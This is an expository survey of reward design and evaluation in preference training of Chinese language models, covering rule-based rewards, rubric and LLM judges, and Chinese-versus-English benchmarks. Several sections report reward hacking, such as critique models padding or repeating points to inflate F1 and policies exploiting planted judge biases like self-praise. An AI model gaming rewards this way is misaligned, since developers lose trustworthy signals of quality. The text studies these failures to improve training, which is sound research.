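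Simple rules do worse when the correct answer is a phrase or sentence. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) compares model judgements with two such rules. One gives a reward of 1 if the reference appears anywhere in the answer, which a policy could exploit by listing several possible answers. The other uses Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. If the reference is "higher interest rates lower bond prices", the correct answer "bond prices fall when interest rates rise" scores 0.44, while the false answer "higher interest rates raise bond prices" scores 0.71.

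For the summary, a program can count the bullet points, but three empty ones would also pass. The reward therefore needs a second part that measures content. *AutoRule* (2025) simply adds the parts:

reward = (s₁ + … + s_K) / K + r − β · KL.

Here each s is 1 if an LLM judge finds that the answer satisfies a given rule and 0 if not, K is the number of rules, and r is the ordinary reward model's score. The developers expect the judge to make fewer errors when answering yes-or-no questions than when giving an overall score.

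Because the parts are added together, their relative size matters. The rules contribute at most 1, whereas the reward model's scores have no fixed range. Suppose one summary satisfies all four rules and has a reward model score of 0.5, while another satisfies two and scores 1.2. Their totals before the KL penalty are 1.5 and 1.7, so training favours the summary that breaks two rules.

A developer can avoid this by making a rule a condition for any reward. When Zhipu trained GLM-4.5 to call software tools, it gave a reward of 1 only if the call had the correct format and every field matched the annotated call. A policy that never succeeds learns little from such a strict reward.

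A program can count the characters in the essay but cannot measure how vivid the memories are. To judge that, the developer has to use either a reward model trained on people's comparisons or a generative reward model. Alibaba chose the first option for Qwen3's prompts without reference answers, partly to make Qwen3 more engaging.

All three prompts can share a GRPO run even though their rewards have different scales, because GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. It never compares an essay's score of 3 with a score of 1 for a correct speed. Scale matters only when several signals apply to the same answer.

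### What each company combines

Qwen3's general training covers more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria. People supply the comparisons used to train the preference reward model, and fixed rules score instruction following and formatting where a program can check them.

Zhipu divided the roughly 5,000 prompts for GLM-4.5's broadest general training into 139 detailed categories. Annotators chose the better answer based on instruction following, safety and factual correctness. The developers combined the reward model trained on these choices with LLM judges, which used different rubrics (lists of scoring criteria) depending on whether the prompt had an objectively correct answer. *GLM-4.5* does not give the formula for combining the reward model with the judges.

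A separate part of the training focused on instruction following. The developers listed 151 types of constraint, such as those on content and format, and assembled difficult prompts covering them all. They scored answers with fixed rules, a trained reward model and a critique model. The score on SysBench, an instruction-following test, rose along with the reward, and they saw no clear evidence of reward hacking up to roughly 1,000 steps.

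This is encouraging, but the training run excluded the other general tasks, and the developers report no run with the reward model alone, so it is unclear whether the combination prevented hacking or whether a single reward would also have lasted 1,000 steps. SysBench also measures much the same ability the reward was designed to improve. Its scores might not change if answers became longer or duller while still following every instruction.

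Zhipu first defined three aims for GLM-5. The most basic is correctness, which includes following instructions, getting facts right and writing fluently. The second is emotional intelligence, meaning empathy, insight and a natural style. The third is high quality in particular tasks such as translation and role-play. *GLM-5* explains that correctness comes first because a polished answer with a factual error can mislead the user.

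The developers combined three kinds of reward because each has a different weakness. Rules are precise but cover only what a program can check. Outcome reward models, which Zhipu uses alongside generative ones, give consistent scores and are efficient to train with, but a policy can exploit superficial patterns in them. Generative reward models are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more.

Random variation in a judge's scores may be a smaller problem than a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, because averaging reduces only the variation. If a judge's scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of 1, the average of four independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.5. However, repeated judgements take more compute and are not always necessary. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* reports that one judgement by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was enough when the model had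 a reference answer. Essays have no reference answer, so judgements of them probably vary more.

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (ByteDance, 2025) describes two reward models trained on human comparisons. For some types of task, a Bradley-Terry reward model picks the best of several answers from the SFT model. During PPO, the policy's reward comes from a generative reward model and from task-specific checks, such as running code in an isolated environment.

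The chosen answer presumably serves as a standard for judging new ones, much like Zhipu's reference baseline. If so, the policy can no longer gain by continually raising the Bradley-Terry score. The reward model's biases could still matter, because a bias toward long answers would produce long reference answers.

Another option is to combine the data instead of the scores. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) trains one reward model on both kinds of data, using the Bradley-Terry loss for human preferences and cross-entropy loss for reasoning answers labelled right or wrong. In its usual form, cross-entropy loss treats a score of zero as a 50% chance that the answer is correct. A wrong solution adds 0.31 to the loss if its score is −1 and 4.02 if its score is 4. The right-or-wrong labels therefore determine what a score of zero means for mathematics problems, but not for essays.

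### From comparing answers to writing them

As programs take over part of the scoring, people shift towards preparing the problems and correct answers those programs need. For GLM-4.5's training on function calls, Zhipu annotated the correct call at each step. For GLM-5, it worked with outside annotation companies to develop mathematics and science problems, including some designed to require tools.

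Checking such questions carefully can matter more than having many of them. In an experiment on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test, Zhipu got the best results by training only on a small set of expert-verified multiple-choice questions. Adding questions of mixed quality made the results clearly worse. If the answer key a rule relies on is wrong, the policy learns the wrong answer.

GLM-5's developers also brought back answers written by people. Comparing a model's own answers with each other may not be enough to correct their formulaic style. If all 32 answers in a GRPO group open with the same stock phrase, the differences between their rewards contain no information about that phrase. An expert's answer can provide an opening that the policy would rarely have generated.

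The developers call these expert answers anchors for style and quality, but do not say whether the policy learned to imitate them or a judge used them for comparison. The difference matters because imitation can make a rare phrasing more likely, while a judge can reward it only if the policy produces it at least occasionally. *GLM-5* also does not report the number of expert answers or any test without them.

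### The policy as its own judge

DeepSeek moved to written judgements in stages. DeepSeek-V3's reward model started from the SFT model, and its preference data included both the reward and the reasoning behind it. The developers believed this reduced reward hacking on some tasks. With DeepSeek-V4, the policy itself became the judge for tasks that a program cannot check.

DeepSeek prepared prompts with rubrics to guide these judgements. A rubric for the kitchen essay might check for a specific memory, a single setting and the absence of stock phrases. DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning to improve the policy's judging, so it learned to write and judge together. People now supply only a small set of annotations. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the scoring as highly robust and the performance as superior, but gives no figures for either claim.

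*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) provides better evidence that a model can help to train itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on user requests whose answers no program can check. They compared a copy of Qwen3-8B, prompted to act as a judge, with two reward models that output only a score.

| Source of reward | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, uncorrected | Arena-Hard 2.0, hard prompts | Arena-Hard 2.0, creative writing |
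|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.1 | 65.1 | 22.4 | 33.3 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 70.9 | 71.2 | 25.4 | 57.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.6 | 72.3 | 26.4 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 71.4 | 77.1 | 32.7 | 61.9 |

The prompted judge produced the best policy on all four measures without additional preference training. Its lead over Athene's reward model on AlpacaEval shrinks from 5.9 points to 0.5 after correction for length, so longer answers probably explain much of that gain. Its lead on hard prompts is more convincing: 6.3 points over the next best, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points on each score. But language models also grade both benchmarks and may share some of the judge's preferences.

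A policy that judges its own answers may miss its own errors. If it has learned a false date, it will probably approve an answer that contains it. When training changes the judge along with the policy, as it does for DeepSeek-V4, the same essay might also score 7 early in the run and 8 later. GRPO can tolerate this because it compares answers scored at the same point in training, but developers can no longer take a rising reward as a sign that the essays are improving.

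### Critiques that earn reward without improving

Developers often train a generative reward model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for choosing the same answer as the annotators. Because there are only two choices, the model can often be right for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, shows how common this is by comparing models' critiques with human ones from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their preferences in writing.

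When the models chose the correct answer, their critiques were still flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter generative reward model. In one example, two answers offered comfort to a friend who had lost a job. The human annotator criticized one answer for dismissing the friend's feelings, while a generative reward model preferred it for its upbeat energy. Some critiques counted as flawed may be valid, because the method counts a critique as flawed when it differs too much from the annotator's.

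The researchers therefore added a reward for resembling the human annotator's critique. A wrong choice earns 0, and a correct one earns 1 plus up to 1 more for a similar critique. They first measured similarity by recall, the share of the annotator's points that the model also made. The model learned to write a great many points, which raised its training reward but lowered its accuracy on benchmarks.

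They then used F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's points that match the annotator's:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

If the annotator names two faults and the model lists ten, including both, recall is 1 but precision is only 0.2. F1 is therefore 0.33, below the 0.5 threshold for the extra reward.

With longer training, the model began to exploit the reward in another way, by repeating the same criticism many times. The extra reward rose while the model's choices became less accurate. For example, if the model makes three points and one matches one of the annotator's two, its F1 is 0.4. If it states the matching point eight times and the scoring model counts each repetition, precision rises from 0.33 to 0.8 and F1 to 0.62. The researchers responded by instructing the scoring model to check for repetition first.

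Human critiques seem to help once such exploits are under control. Only about 36,000 of the 164,000 training pairs included human critiques, so the researchers trained another model to predict the extra reward for the rest. They had to keep updating it because its predictions became less accurate as the critiques changed. The resulting 7-billion-parameter reward model reportedly averages 64.8% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% without the extra reward. However, the seven listed results average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points instead of 3.2.

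The effect on a policy was larger. After 100 steps of GRPO, the policy trained with the critique-based reward model won 52% of comparisons on Arena-Hard and lost 39%, and its answers were shorter. Four LLM judges made the comparisons, so people have not yet confirmed the gain.

In *EnGRICH* (2026), one model writes one to five decisive points about the two answers without seeing the human critique or the correct choice. The developers remove the critique's final choice, and another model labels how the critique deals with each point. A program calculates F1 from these labels. Removing the final choice prevents the second model from rewarding a weak critique for reaching the right verdict, but the points still depend on a language model's judgment of what matters.

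### Learning a judge's biases

Rubrics divide quality into separate criteria, but the judge applying them can still be biased. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added such biases to see when a policy began to exploit them. One judge scored the answer on the rubric. Another added 0.5 if the answer contained a particular feature, such as certain words, a blessing, a set format or self-praise.

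The researchers, at Tsinghua and two other Chinese universities, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on instruction-following and medical prompts. The model exploited the bias in six of eight settings, beginning between steps 68 and 478. On the instruction-following prompts, it began exploiting the bonus for particular words at about step 116, but the bonus for self-praise only at about step 478. Early in training, the favoured words were slightly more common in good answers, while self-praise was more common in poor ones. The model therefore used more of the favoured words as it improved, and began exploiting that bonus sooner.

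Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the policy's scores considerably. On an instruction-following test, the policy scored 23.7 after training with the bonus, compared with 33.3 after training without a bonus and 31.7 before any training. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, the corresponding scores were 36.1, 47.4 and 42.8.

All six cases of hacking began well within GLM-4.5's 1,000 steps, so the absence of obvious hacking at Zhipu is some evidence in favour of its reward. But a natural bias may be much weaker than a bonus of 0.5, and a policy may take longer to exploit it. Zhipu also had no unbiased score to compare with its reward.

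### When a higher rubric score means a worse answer

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI tested whether gains with one judge carry over to stronger ones. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions, each with its own weighted rubric. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the training judge considered satisfied. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B as the weak and strong training judges, then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 apply the same rubrics.

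With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. All three panel models rejected a growing share of the criteria that this judge newly marked as satisfied. On medical questions, the share grew from 39% to 65% during training, and on science questions from 63% to 75%. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

Both judges accepted answers that met only part of a criterion. For example, a judge might accept an answer that mentions fever when the criterion requires fever and a stiff neck. Both also gave credit for things an answer only implied, and accepted related ideas in place of the required ones. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as the other judge.

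Some problems remained even with a better judge. On medical questions, when the panel used the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the strong judge for 86% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model for 78%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

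Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the rubrics' weight goes to content an answer should include, and less than 9% to errors or other faults it should avoid. Suppose nine of ten equally weighted criteria ask for particular content and the tenth forbids false claims. An answer with four of the required items and no false claims scores 0.5. Adding two more items and a false claim raises the score to 0.6. The explanation fits the results, but they did not test it by training a model with different weights. They also ran each experiment only once and used model judges for the comparisons without a rubric.

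They did find a cheaper way to detect a weak judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developers measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked, even though the training reward was still rising. Developers could use the gap to decide when to stop training, but it doesn't detect faults that the rubric leaves out.

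To address those faults, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving more weight to errors, adding criteria for specific faults and updating rubrics during training. People could also read the policy's answers without a rubric and note what the criteria miss. DeepSeek-V4's training would be an obvious place to try this, but *DeepSeek-V4* describes the method without a sample rubric, so outsiders cannot tell how much its rubrics already penalise padding or false claims.

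## Judging the aligned model in Chinese and in English

A policy can earn a higher reward without giving better answers, so developers also need to test the finished model in other ways. Zhipu used only Chinese instructions to compare ChatGLM before and after preference training, first with GPT-4 as the judge and then with human annotators. Baichuan had outside experts score its model and also ran public benchmarks, mostly in English. More recently, DeepSeek has published much larger comparisons of Chinese writing, and a US government centre has asked Chinese models political questions in several languages.

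### How AlignBench scores an answer

Zhipu's automatic test was *AlignBench* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2023), which has 683 Chinese questions in eight categories. Liu, Lei and colleagues collected the questions from an online chat service and from researchers who wrote difficult problems. They left out unclear and sensitive questions, so the benchmark does not test how a model handles dangerous or political requests. To make the test harder, they had GPT-3.5, ChatGLM and the Chinese chatbot Sparkdesk answer each question, had GPT-4 score the answers, and discarded the half of the questions with the highest average scores. An early ChatGLM's scores therefore affected which questions were kept, which may put later ChatGLM models at a slight disadvantage against other companies' models.

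GPT-4 drafted each reference answer, and annotators corrected it. For the two thirds of questions that depend on factual knowledge, the annotators searched the web and recorded their sources. For a question about whether a clarinet and a soprano saxophone are in the same key, the annotator quoted two encyclopedia entries to support the reference answer.

To score a model, GPT-4 receives the question, the model's answer and the reference answer. It rates the model's answer on criteria suited to the task, such as creativity for writing or logical coherence for reasoning, and then gives a final score from 1 to 10. The instructions set the reference answer at 8, so a 9 means GPT-4 rated the model's answer above the reference, which is a corrected version of GPT-4's own answer.

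The total score is the average of two figures, one for mathematics and logic and one for the other six categories. Mathematics and logic therefore count for half of the total, although they make up only 204 of the 683 questions.

Liu and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with human scores for eight models' answers to 400 questions. Excluding pairs that either scored as a tie, GPT-4 and the annotators agreed on the better answer 75% of the time. Agreement was 82% on advanced Chinese, which covers China's language, culture and history, but only 70% on writing and 68% on open questions. The annotators also saw the reference answer, which probably brought their scores closer to GPT-4's.

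When Liu and colleagues averaged the scores for each of the eight models, the human and GPT-4 averages correlated at 0.998. But the models ranged from GPT-4 to a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. A judge can rank such different models correctly and still be poor at comparing two versions of the same model, which is what Zhipu needed it to do.

GPT-4 may also favour answers that resemble its own, and it wrote the first drafts of the reference answers. Other teams have since used different judges. *COIG-P* (2025), which describes a Chinese preference dataset, used GPT-4o because of limited computing resources and retested the other models with it. AlignBench scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same judge.

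The benchmark is not independent of ChatGLM either, since six of the eleven people on Hou's team also worked on AlignBench.

### ChatGLM's results by category

The table shows GPT-4's average scores before and after PPO.

| Category | Questions | 6B, SFT | 6B, PPO | 32B, SFT | 32B, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic language tasks | 68 | 5.21 | 5.28 | 6.53 | 7.06 |
| Advanced Chinese | 58 | 5.17 | 5.08 | 6.62 | 6.97 |
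| Open questions | 38 | 6.55 | 6.84 | 7.13 | 8.18 |
| Writing | 75 | 6.72 | 7.13 | 7.45 | 7.92 |
| Role-play | 116 | 6.34 | 6.16 | 7.38 | 7.96 |
| Professional knowledge | 124 | 4.80 | 5.93 | 7.47 | 7.27 |
| Logic | 92 | 4.02 | 3.90 | 5.42 | 6.02 |
| Mathematics | 112 | 2.71 | 3.57 | 5.87 | 5.85 |
| Total | 683 | 4.58 | 4.90 | 6.37 | 6.75 |

The larger model's total rose by 0.38. If every question counted equally, the gain would be 0.33, so the extra weight on mathematics and logic makes little difference here.

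Hou and colleagues conclude from the larger model's gains in writing, open questions and role-play that their reward model suits creative tasks better than mathematics and logic. They suggest that people's preferences depend more on style and format than on careful reasoning. The flat mathematics score fits this explanation, but the logic score rose by 0.60, more than the scores for writing or role-play.

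The smaller model fits it even less well. Its largest gains were in professional knowledge (1.13) and mathematics (0.86), while its role-play score fell by 0.18. Only basic language tasks, open questions and writing improved at both sizes. The two models had different reward models, which may explain some of the differences between them.

Some of the changes are also small enough to be due to chance. If the change in score from one version to the other has a standard deviation of 2 points across questions, the 95% margin of error is about 0.5 for a category of 58 questions and 0.2 for the total. By this estimate, the larger model's overall gain is probably real, but neither its gain of 0.35 in advanced Chinese nor the smaller model's loss of 0.09 is clearly different from zero. Zhipu focused its preference training on Chinese, yet the category most specific to Chinese improved little. Many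 questions in that category depend on knowledge of culture and history, which a model acquires mostly in pretraining and may not learn from an annotator's choice between two answers.

GPT-4's weaker agreement with people matters most for open questions. GPT-4 and the annotators agreed least in that category, and the larger ChatGLM model made its biggest gain there, 1.05. The model's answers also became longer, which may have raised GPT-4's scores.

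### How much 400 human comparisons can show

Zhipu therefore also had people compare the larger model's answers before and after PPO on 400 Chinese instructions, 50 in each of eight categories. Two annotators judged each pair of answers. Hou and colleagues made ties easy to declare so that a win would mean a clear advantage.

The PPO model won 30% of the comparisons, lost 15%, and tied in the other 55%, where the annotators saw no clear difference. The "15% more wins" reported in the paper's abstract is the difference between the win and loss rates.

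A small sample makes the results for single categories uncertain. If w is the share of wins, l the share of losses and n the number of instructions, the 95% margin of error on the difference w − l is about

1.96 · √( [ w + l − (w − l)² ] / n ).

The multilingual category had 32% wins and 24% losses, a difference of 8 points. The formula gives a margin of 21 points, so the true difference could plausibly lie between −13 and +29. The table shows the same calculation for each category, with all figures in percentages or percentage points.

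| Category | PPO wins | Ties | SFT wins | Difference | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 40 | 52 | 8 | +32 | ±17 |
| Role-play | 42 | 42 | 16 | +26 | ±20 |
| Knowledge | 36 | 50 | 14 | +22 | ±19 |
| Programming | 22 | 72 | 6 | +16 | ±14 |
| Semantic extraction | 30 | 50 | 20 | +10 | ±19 |
| Multilingual | 32 | 44 | 24 | +8 | ±21 |
| Logic | 20 | 64 | 16 | +4 | ±17 |
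| Mathematics | 16 | 70 | 14 | +2 | ±15 |
| Overall | 30 | 55 | 15 | +15 | ±6 |

The margins are based on 50 results per category, even though two people judged each pair. Hou and colleagues do not explain how they combined the two judgements. However, every category percentage is an even number, as it would be with 50 combined results, whereas 100 separate judgements would probably have produced some odd ones.

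The overall improvement is well outside the margin of error, as are the gains in creative writing, role-play and knowledge. The gain in programming is only just outside it. Most of the programming instructions asked for practical guidance, such as how to install the Anaconda software on Linux, so the result doesn't show that the model wrote better code.

Hou and colleagues say that the human results agree with GPT-4's. They do for writing, role-play and mathematics, but not for knowledge and logic. People clearly preferred the PPO model on knowledge, but its AlignBench score for professional knowledge fell by 0.20. On logic, people saw almost no difference, while GPT-4 scored the PPO model 0.60 higher. The two tests used different questions, so neither judge is necessarily wrong, but it would be unwise to rely on either judge's result for a single category.

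The multilingual category is the closest Zhipu comes to testing languages other than Chinese. Hou and colleagues do not describe the category, but it may contain tasks such as translation, since all the instructions were in Chinese. The SFT model's win rate was highest in this category, at 24%. Even a clear improvement in this category would not show how well ChatGLM answers someone who writes in English.

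Still, Zhipu's comparison comes closer than most to measuring the effect of preference training, because the PPO model was trained from the SFT model. But the difference between the two models also reflects the human-written examples that Zhipu mixed in to preserve earlier abilities. Hou and colleagues do not mention hiding from annotators which model wrote each answer.

### Baichuan's pass rates

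Baichuan's experts scored each answer separately instead of comparing two. They assessed the model's understanding of the user's intention and the answer's accuracy, language quality, and safety. An answer passed only if it met all four criteria. This is a demanding measure, because if a model met each criterion 90% of the time and its failures were unrelated, only 66% of its answers would pass.

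Lin and colleagues report how many percentage points the pass rate rose after all their optimisations:

| Ability | Gain in pass rate |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 28 |
| Knowledge questions | 25 |
| Reasoning | 23 |
| Code | 21 |
| Following instructions | 20 |
| Processing information | 18 |
| Role-play | 18 |
| Creative writing | 18 |
| Function calls | 17 |

They do not give the pass rates themselves. A gain of 28 points in mathematics could be a rise from 20% to 48%, which would cut the number of failures by 35%, or from 60% to 88%, which would cut it by 70%.

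Mathematics improved most at Baichuan and least in Zhipu's human test. The difference probably comes from what each company changed between the two versions it tested. Lin and colleagues attribute much of the gain in mathematics to training data that covered more topics and showed solutions in more detail. They credit better instruction following to new ways of constructing instructions with many constraints. They name preference training as a main cause of improvement only for role-play, along with personalised data.

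The tested system also included a 33-billion-parameter model that adds about 30 words of guidance to the user's prompt, so some of the improvement may come from clearer prompts rather than changes to the chat model. To measure the effect of preference training, the experts would have had to score the same system twice, once with the merged SFT model and once with the policy trained from it.

The pass rates also cannot answer whether Chinese and English users benefited equally, because Lin and colleagues report them by ability, not by language.

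### Baichuan's public benchmarks

For its public tests, Baichuan applied its procedure to the base models Qwen2-72B and Llama-3-70B. The largest improvements over the developers' own chat versions were on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult English requests for which a language model judges the answers. The Qwen2 model scored 75.1 after Baichuan's training, compared with 48.1 for Alibaba's version. The Llama model scored 74.5, compared with 46.6 for Meta's.

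The Llama model also did much better on AlpacaEval 2.0, another English test judged by a language model, scoring 56.9 to the 34.4 of Meta's version. All the other gains were below 10 points. Qwen2's score rose from 59.7 to 69.1 on mathematics and from 77.6 to 80.6 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, but only from 86.0 to 86.6 on the HumanEval coding test. On MT-bench, it rose from 9.12 to 9.23 out of 10. The Llama model's MT-bench score fell from 89.8 to 88.1 out of 100, although Lin and colleagues write that their models consistently outperform the official ones.

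A gain of 27 points on Arena-Hard and almost none on MT-bench could mean that Baichuan's training helped mainly with difficult requests. Earlier models had also left little room for improvement on MT-bench. Baichuan's models may also have learned a style that the judges of Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval favour. Human comparisons of the same answers could help separate these explanations, but Lin and colleagues report none.

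These benchmarks do not isolate preference training either, since they compare each company's whole procedure. The pass rates and the benchmarks also cannot be combined to compare languages, because experts scored Baichuan-Instruct, the internal model, while the public benchmarks were run on the Qwen2 and Llama models.

Baichuan-Instruct was tested on three benchmarks that the company's own researchers helped create. On two, CFBench and SysBench, it scored about the same as Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct. The third, FB-Bench, tests whether a model that meets an objection from the user corrects a real mistake but keeps a right answer. Baichuan-Instruct scored 65.7 for correcting errors and 57.3 for keeping right answers, compared with 69.9 and 55.0 for GPT-4o. Most of the models did worse at keeping right answers than at correcting errors. Lin and colleagues suggest that training a model to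 follow instructions can make it too ready to accept false claims.

### DeepSeek-V4's Chinese writing

By 2026, Chinese developers were comparing their models' Chinese writing with that of the strongest American models. *DeepSeek-V4* reports more than 6,000 such comparisons, all on Chinese prompts. They cover functional writing, such as reports, emails and advertisements, and creative writing, such as fiction, essays and poems. The figures below are percentages of prompts.

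| Test | Opponent | Prompts | V4-Pro wins | Opponent wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional writing | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3,170 | 62.7 | 34.1 | 3.2 |
| Creative writing, following instructions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,837 | 60.0 | 39.4 | 0.5 |
| Creative writing, quality | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,837 | 77.5 | 22.3 | 0.2 |
| Complex or multi-turn writing | Claude Opus 4.5 | 196 | 45.9 | 52.0 | 2.0 |

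With 3,170 prompts, the margin of error on the difference in functional writing is about 3 points, so chance cannot explain DeepSeek's lead, but the judge's preferences might. The developers label these results "internal evaluation" and do not say whether people or a language model chose the winners. If a DeepSeek model chose them, it could share V4-Pro's preferences, especially since V4 served as its own reward model on tasks that no program can check.

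The developers attribute V4-Pro's lead in functional writing mainly to Gemini sometimes following its own stylistic habits over the user's explicit requirements. That does not fully explain the creative writing results, in which V4-Pro led by 21 points on following instructions but by 55 on quality. In classical poetry, each model followed the instructions better in 24 of 48 cases, but the judges preferred V4-Pro's writing in 39. V4-Pro's one clear weakness was lyrics, where Gemini followed the instructions better in 22 of 30 cases.

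Claude Opus 4.5 led V4-Pro by 6 points on the most demanding prompts, but the margin of error is about 14 points, so either model could be better.

DeepSeek's percentages are not comparable with Zhipu's, because Zhipu's annotators declared a tie in 55% of cases, whereas DeepSeek's judges almost always chose a winner. Excluding ties, ChatGLM's PPO model won 67% of its comparisons with the SFT model, and V4-Pro won 65% of its functional writing comparisons with Gemini.

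For longer office work, DeepSeek had human annotators compare V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 Chinese tasks from 13 industries, including finance, education and law. The annotators did not know which model had produced each result. V4-Pro won or tied 63% of the time, but two equally good models would both exceed 50% because a tie counts for both. With one result per task, the margin of error would be about 17 points. The annotators rated V4-Pro higher for completing the task and for content, but slightly lower for following instructions.

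The developers report no matching test of English writing. They also compare finished models from different companies, so these results do not show how much of V4-Pro's lead came from preference training.

### Political questions in several languages

Differences between languages are easier to detect when evaluators ask a model the same questions in each. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), did this with political questions in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists censorship among the possible risks that DeepSeek's models pose to developers, consumers and US national security. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and found that DeepSeek's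 models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions.

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading Communist Party claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones. The Chinese rate is more than twice the English rate, which does not fit the news site iHLS's description of the behaviour as consistent across the two languages. iHLS puts the number of questions at 190. If CAISI scored one answer per question in each language, the 7-point difference has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the difference is probably real but its size is uncertain.

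CAISI found a wider gap when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a larger set of questions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* scores a model by the average share of the party's talking points that its answers agree with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, close to an updated DeepSeek-R1, but 7% in English and even lower in Spanish and Arabic. These scores are not comparable with the earlier DeepSeek scores because CAISI had changed the questions.

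Safety training could explain the gap between Chinese and English if the examples were mostly Chinese and their effect carried over only partly to other languages. But the model may also have learned official positions from Chinese web pages in pretraining. Asking the base model, the SFT model and the final policy the same questions would help distinguish these causes.

The result also depends on whose safety standard applies. CAISI counts agreement with the party's positions as a fault, while China's national standards require companies to label some criticism of party rule as unsafe. A model could therefore do worse on CAISI's test because its developer had followed Chinese rules more closely. CAISI was also not neutral. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* notes that CAISI's report called Chinese models "adversary AI" and followed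 a White House plan to test whether they repeat state narratives.

These objections apply more to the scores than to the difference between Kimi's Chinese and English answers, since CAISI used the same standard for both. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as US frontier models to obey malicious instructions that diverted it from the user's task. The objections matter less here, because neither government is likely to consider that behaviour safe. Axios does not break this figure down by language.

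### What a fair comparison needs

Comparing a model's Chinese and English scores fairly requires matched prompts, since the questions in one language may be easier. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Pro answered 57.9% of questions correctly on SimpleQA-Verified, an English test of factual knowledge, and 84.4% on Chinese-SimpleQA, which has different questions. All six models compared did better on the Chinese test, by 10 to 39 points, so its questions are probably easier. The gap between two models on the same test is more informative. V4-Pro trailed Gemini by 17.7 points on the English test but only 1.5 on the Chinese one.

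*YuLan* (2024), which describes an open language model, has a similar problem. It reports AlpacaEval results for English and AlignBench results for Chinese, and concludes that models' alignment in the two languages is "quite different". Because the two benchmarks also use different tasks and scoring methods, language may be only part of the reason.

Professional translators could prepare the same set of prompts in both languages. To avoid the gaps in translated tests such as M-RewardBench, researchers could add prompts from native users of each language and report the results separately. They could also use rankings from a public site such as Chatbot Arena, where the prompts may be more natural, but people who write in Chinese may ask for different things than people who write in English.

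Native annotators are important because they notice faults that others may miss. In DeepSeek's office tasks, for example, V4-Pro had an advantage because it used the standard Chinese system of numbered headings. A reader unfamiliar with Chinese office documents might not know that a business report should use this system.

If a language model does the judging, researchers need to check it against native readers in each language. Suppose preference training improves 70% of answers in each language and makes the rest worse. A judge that picks the better answer 80% of the time in English and 65% of the time in Chinese would produce win rates of 62% and 56%, so the training would appear less effective in Chinese. Liu and colleagues checked GPT-4 as a judge of Chinese, but correcting for a difference like this also requires the same check in English on comparable questions.

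The table shows which of these conditions the main reports meet.

| Report | Matched prompts | Native annotators | Judge checked in each language | Separate results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | No, Chinese only | Not stated | Chinese only, through AlignBench | Chinese only |
| Lin and colleagues | No | Not stated | Not reported | No |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, writing | No, Chinese only | Judges not named | Not reported | Chinese only |
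| *DeepSeek-V4*, office tasks | No, Chinese only | Human, but not stated if native | Not reported | Chinese only |
| NIST, Kimi K2 Thinking | Yes | Not stated | No figures with the results | Yes |

To find out whether preference training helps users of both languages, a developer would have to compare the SFT model with the policy in each language, using matched prompts. If the policy beat the SFT model by 15 points in Chinese and 5 in English, the training would have helped people writing in Chinese more. CAISI's test of Kimi comes closest to this comparison, but it covers only political questions and only the finished model.

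Such a test need not take much work. If ties were as common as in Zhipu's human evaluation, about 330 prompts per language would measure the difference between the two gains to within 10 points. With two annotators per prompt, that makes 1,320 comparisons, or about 33 days of work for one person at the pace Xiaohongshu reported for its slower three-way comparisons. Xiaohongshu's 29 annotators could finish the Chinese half in less than a day, but a Chinese company would probably have to recruit native English speakers for the English half.
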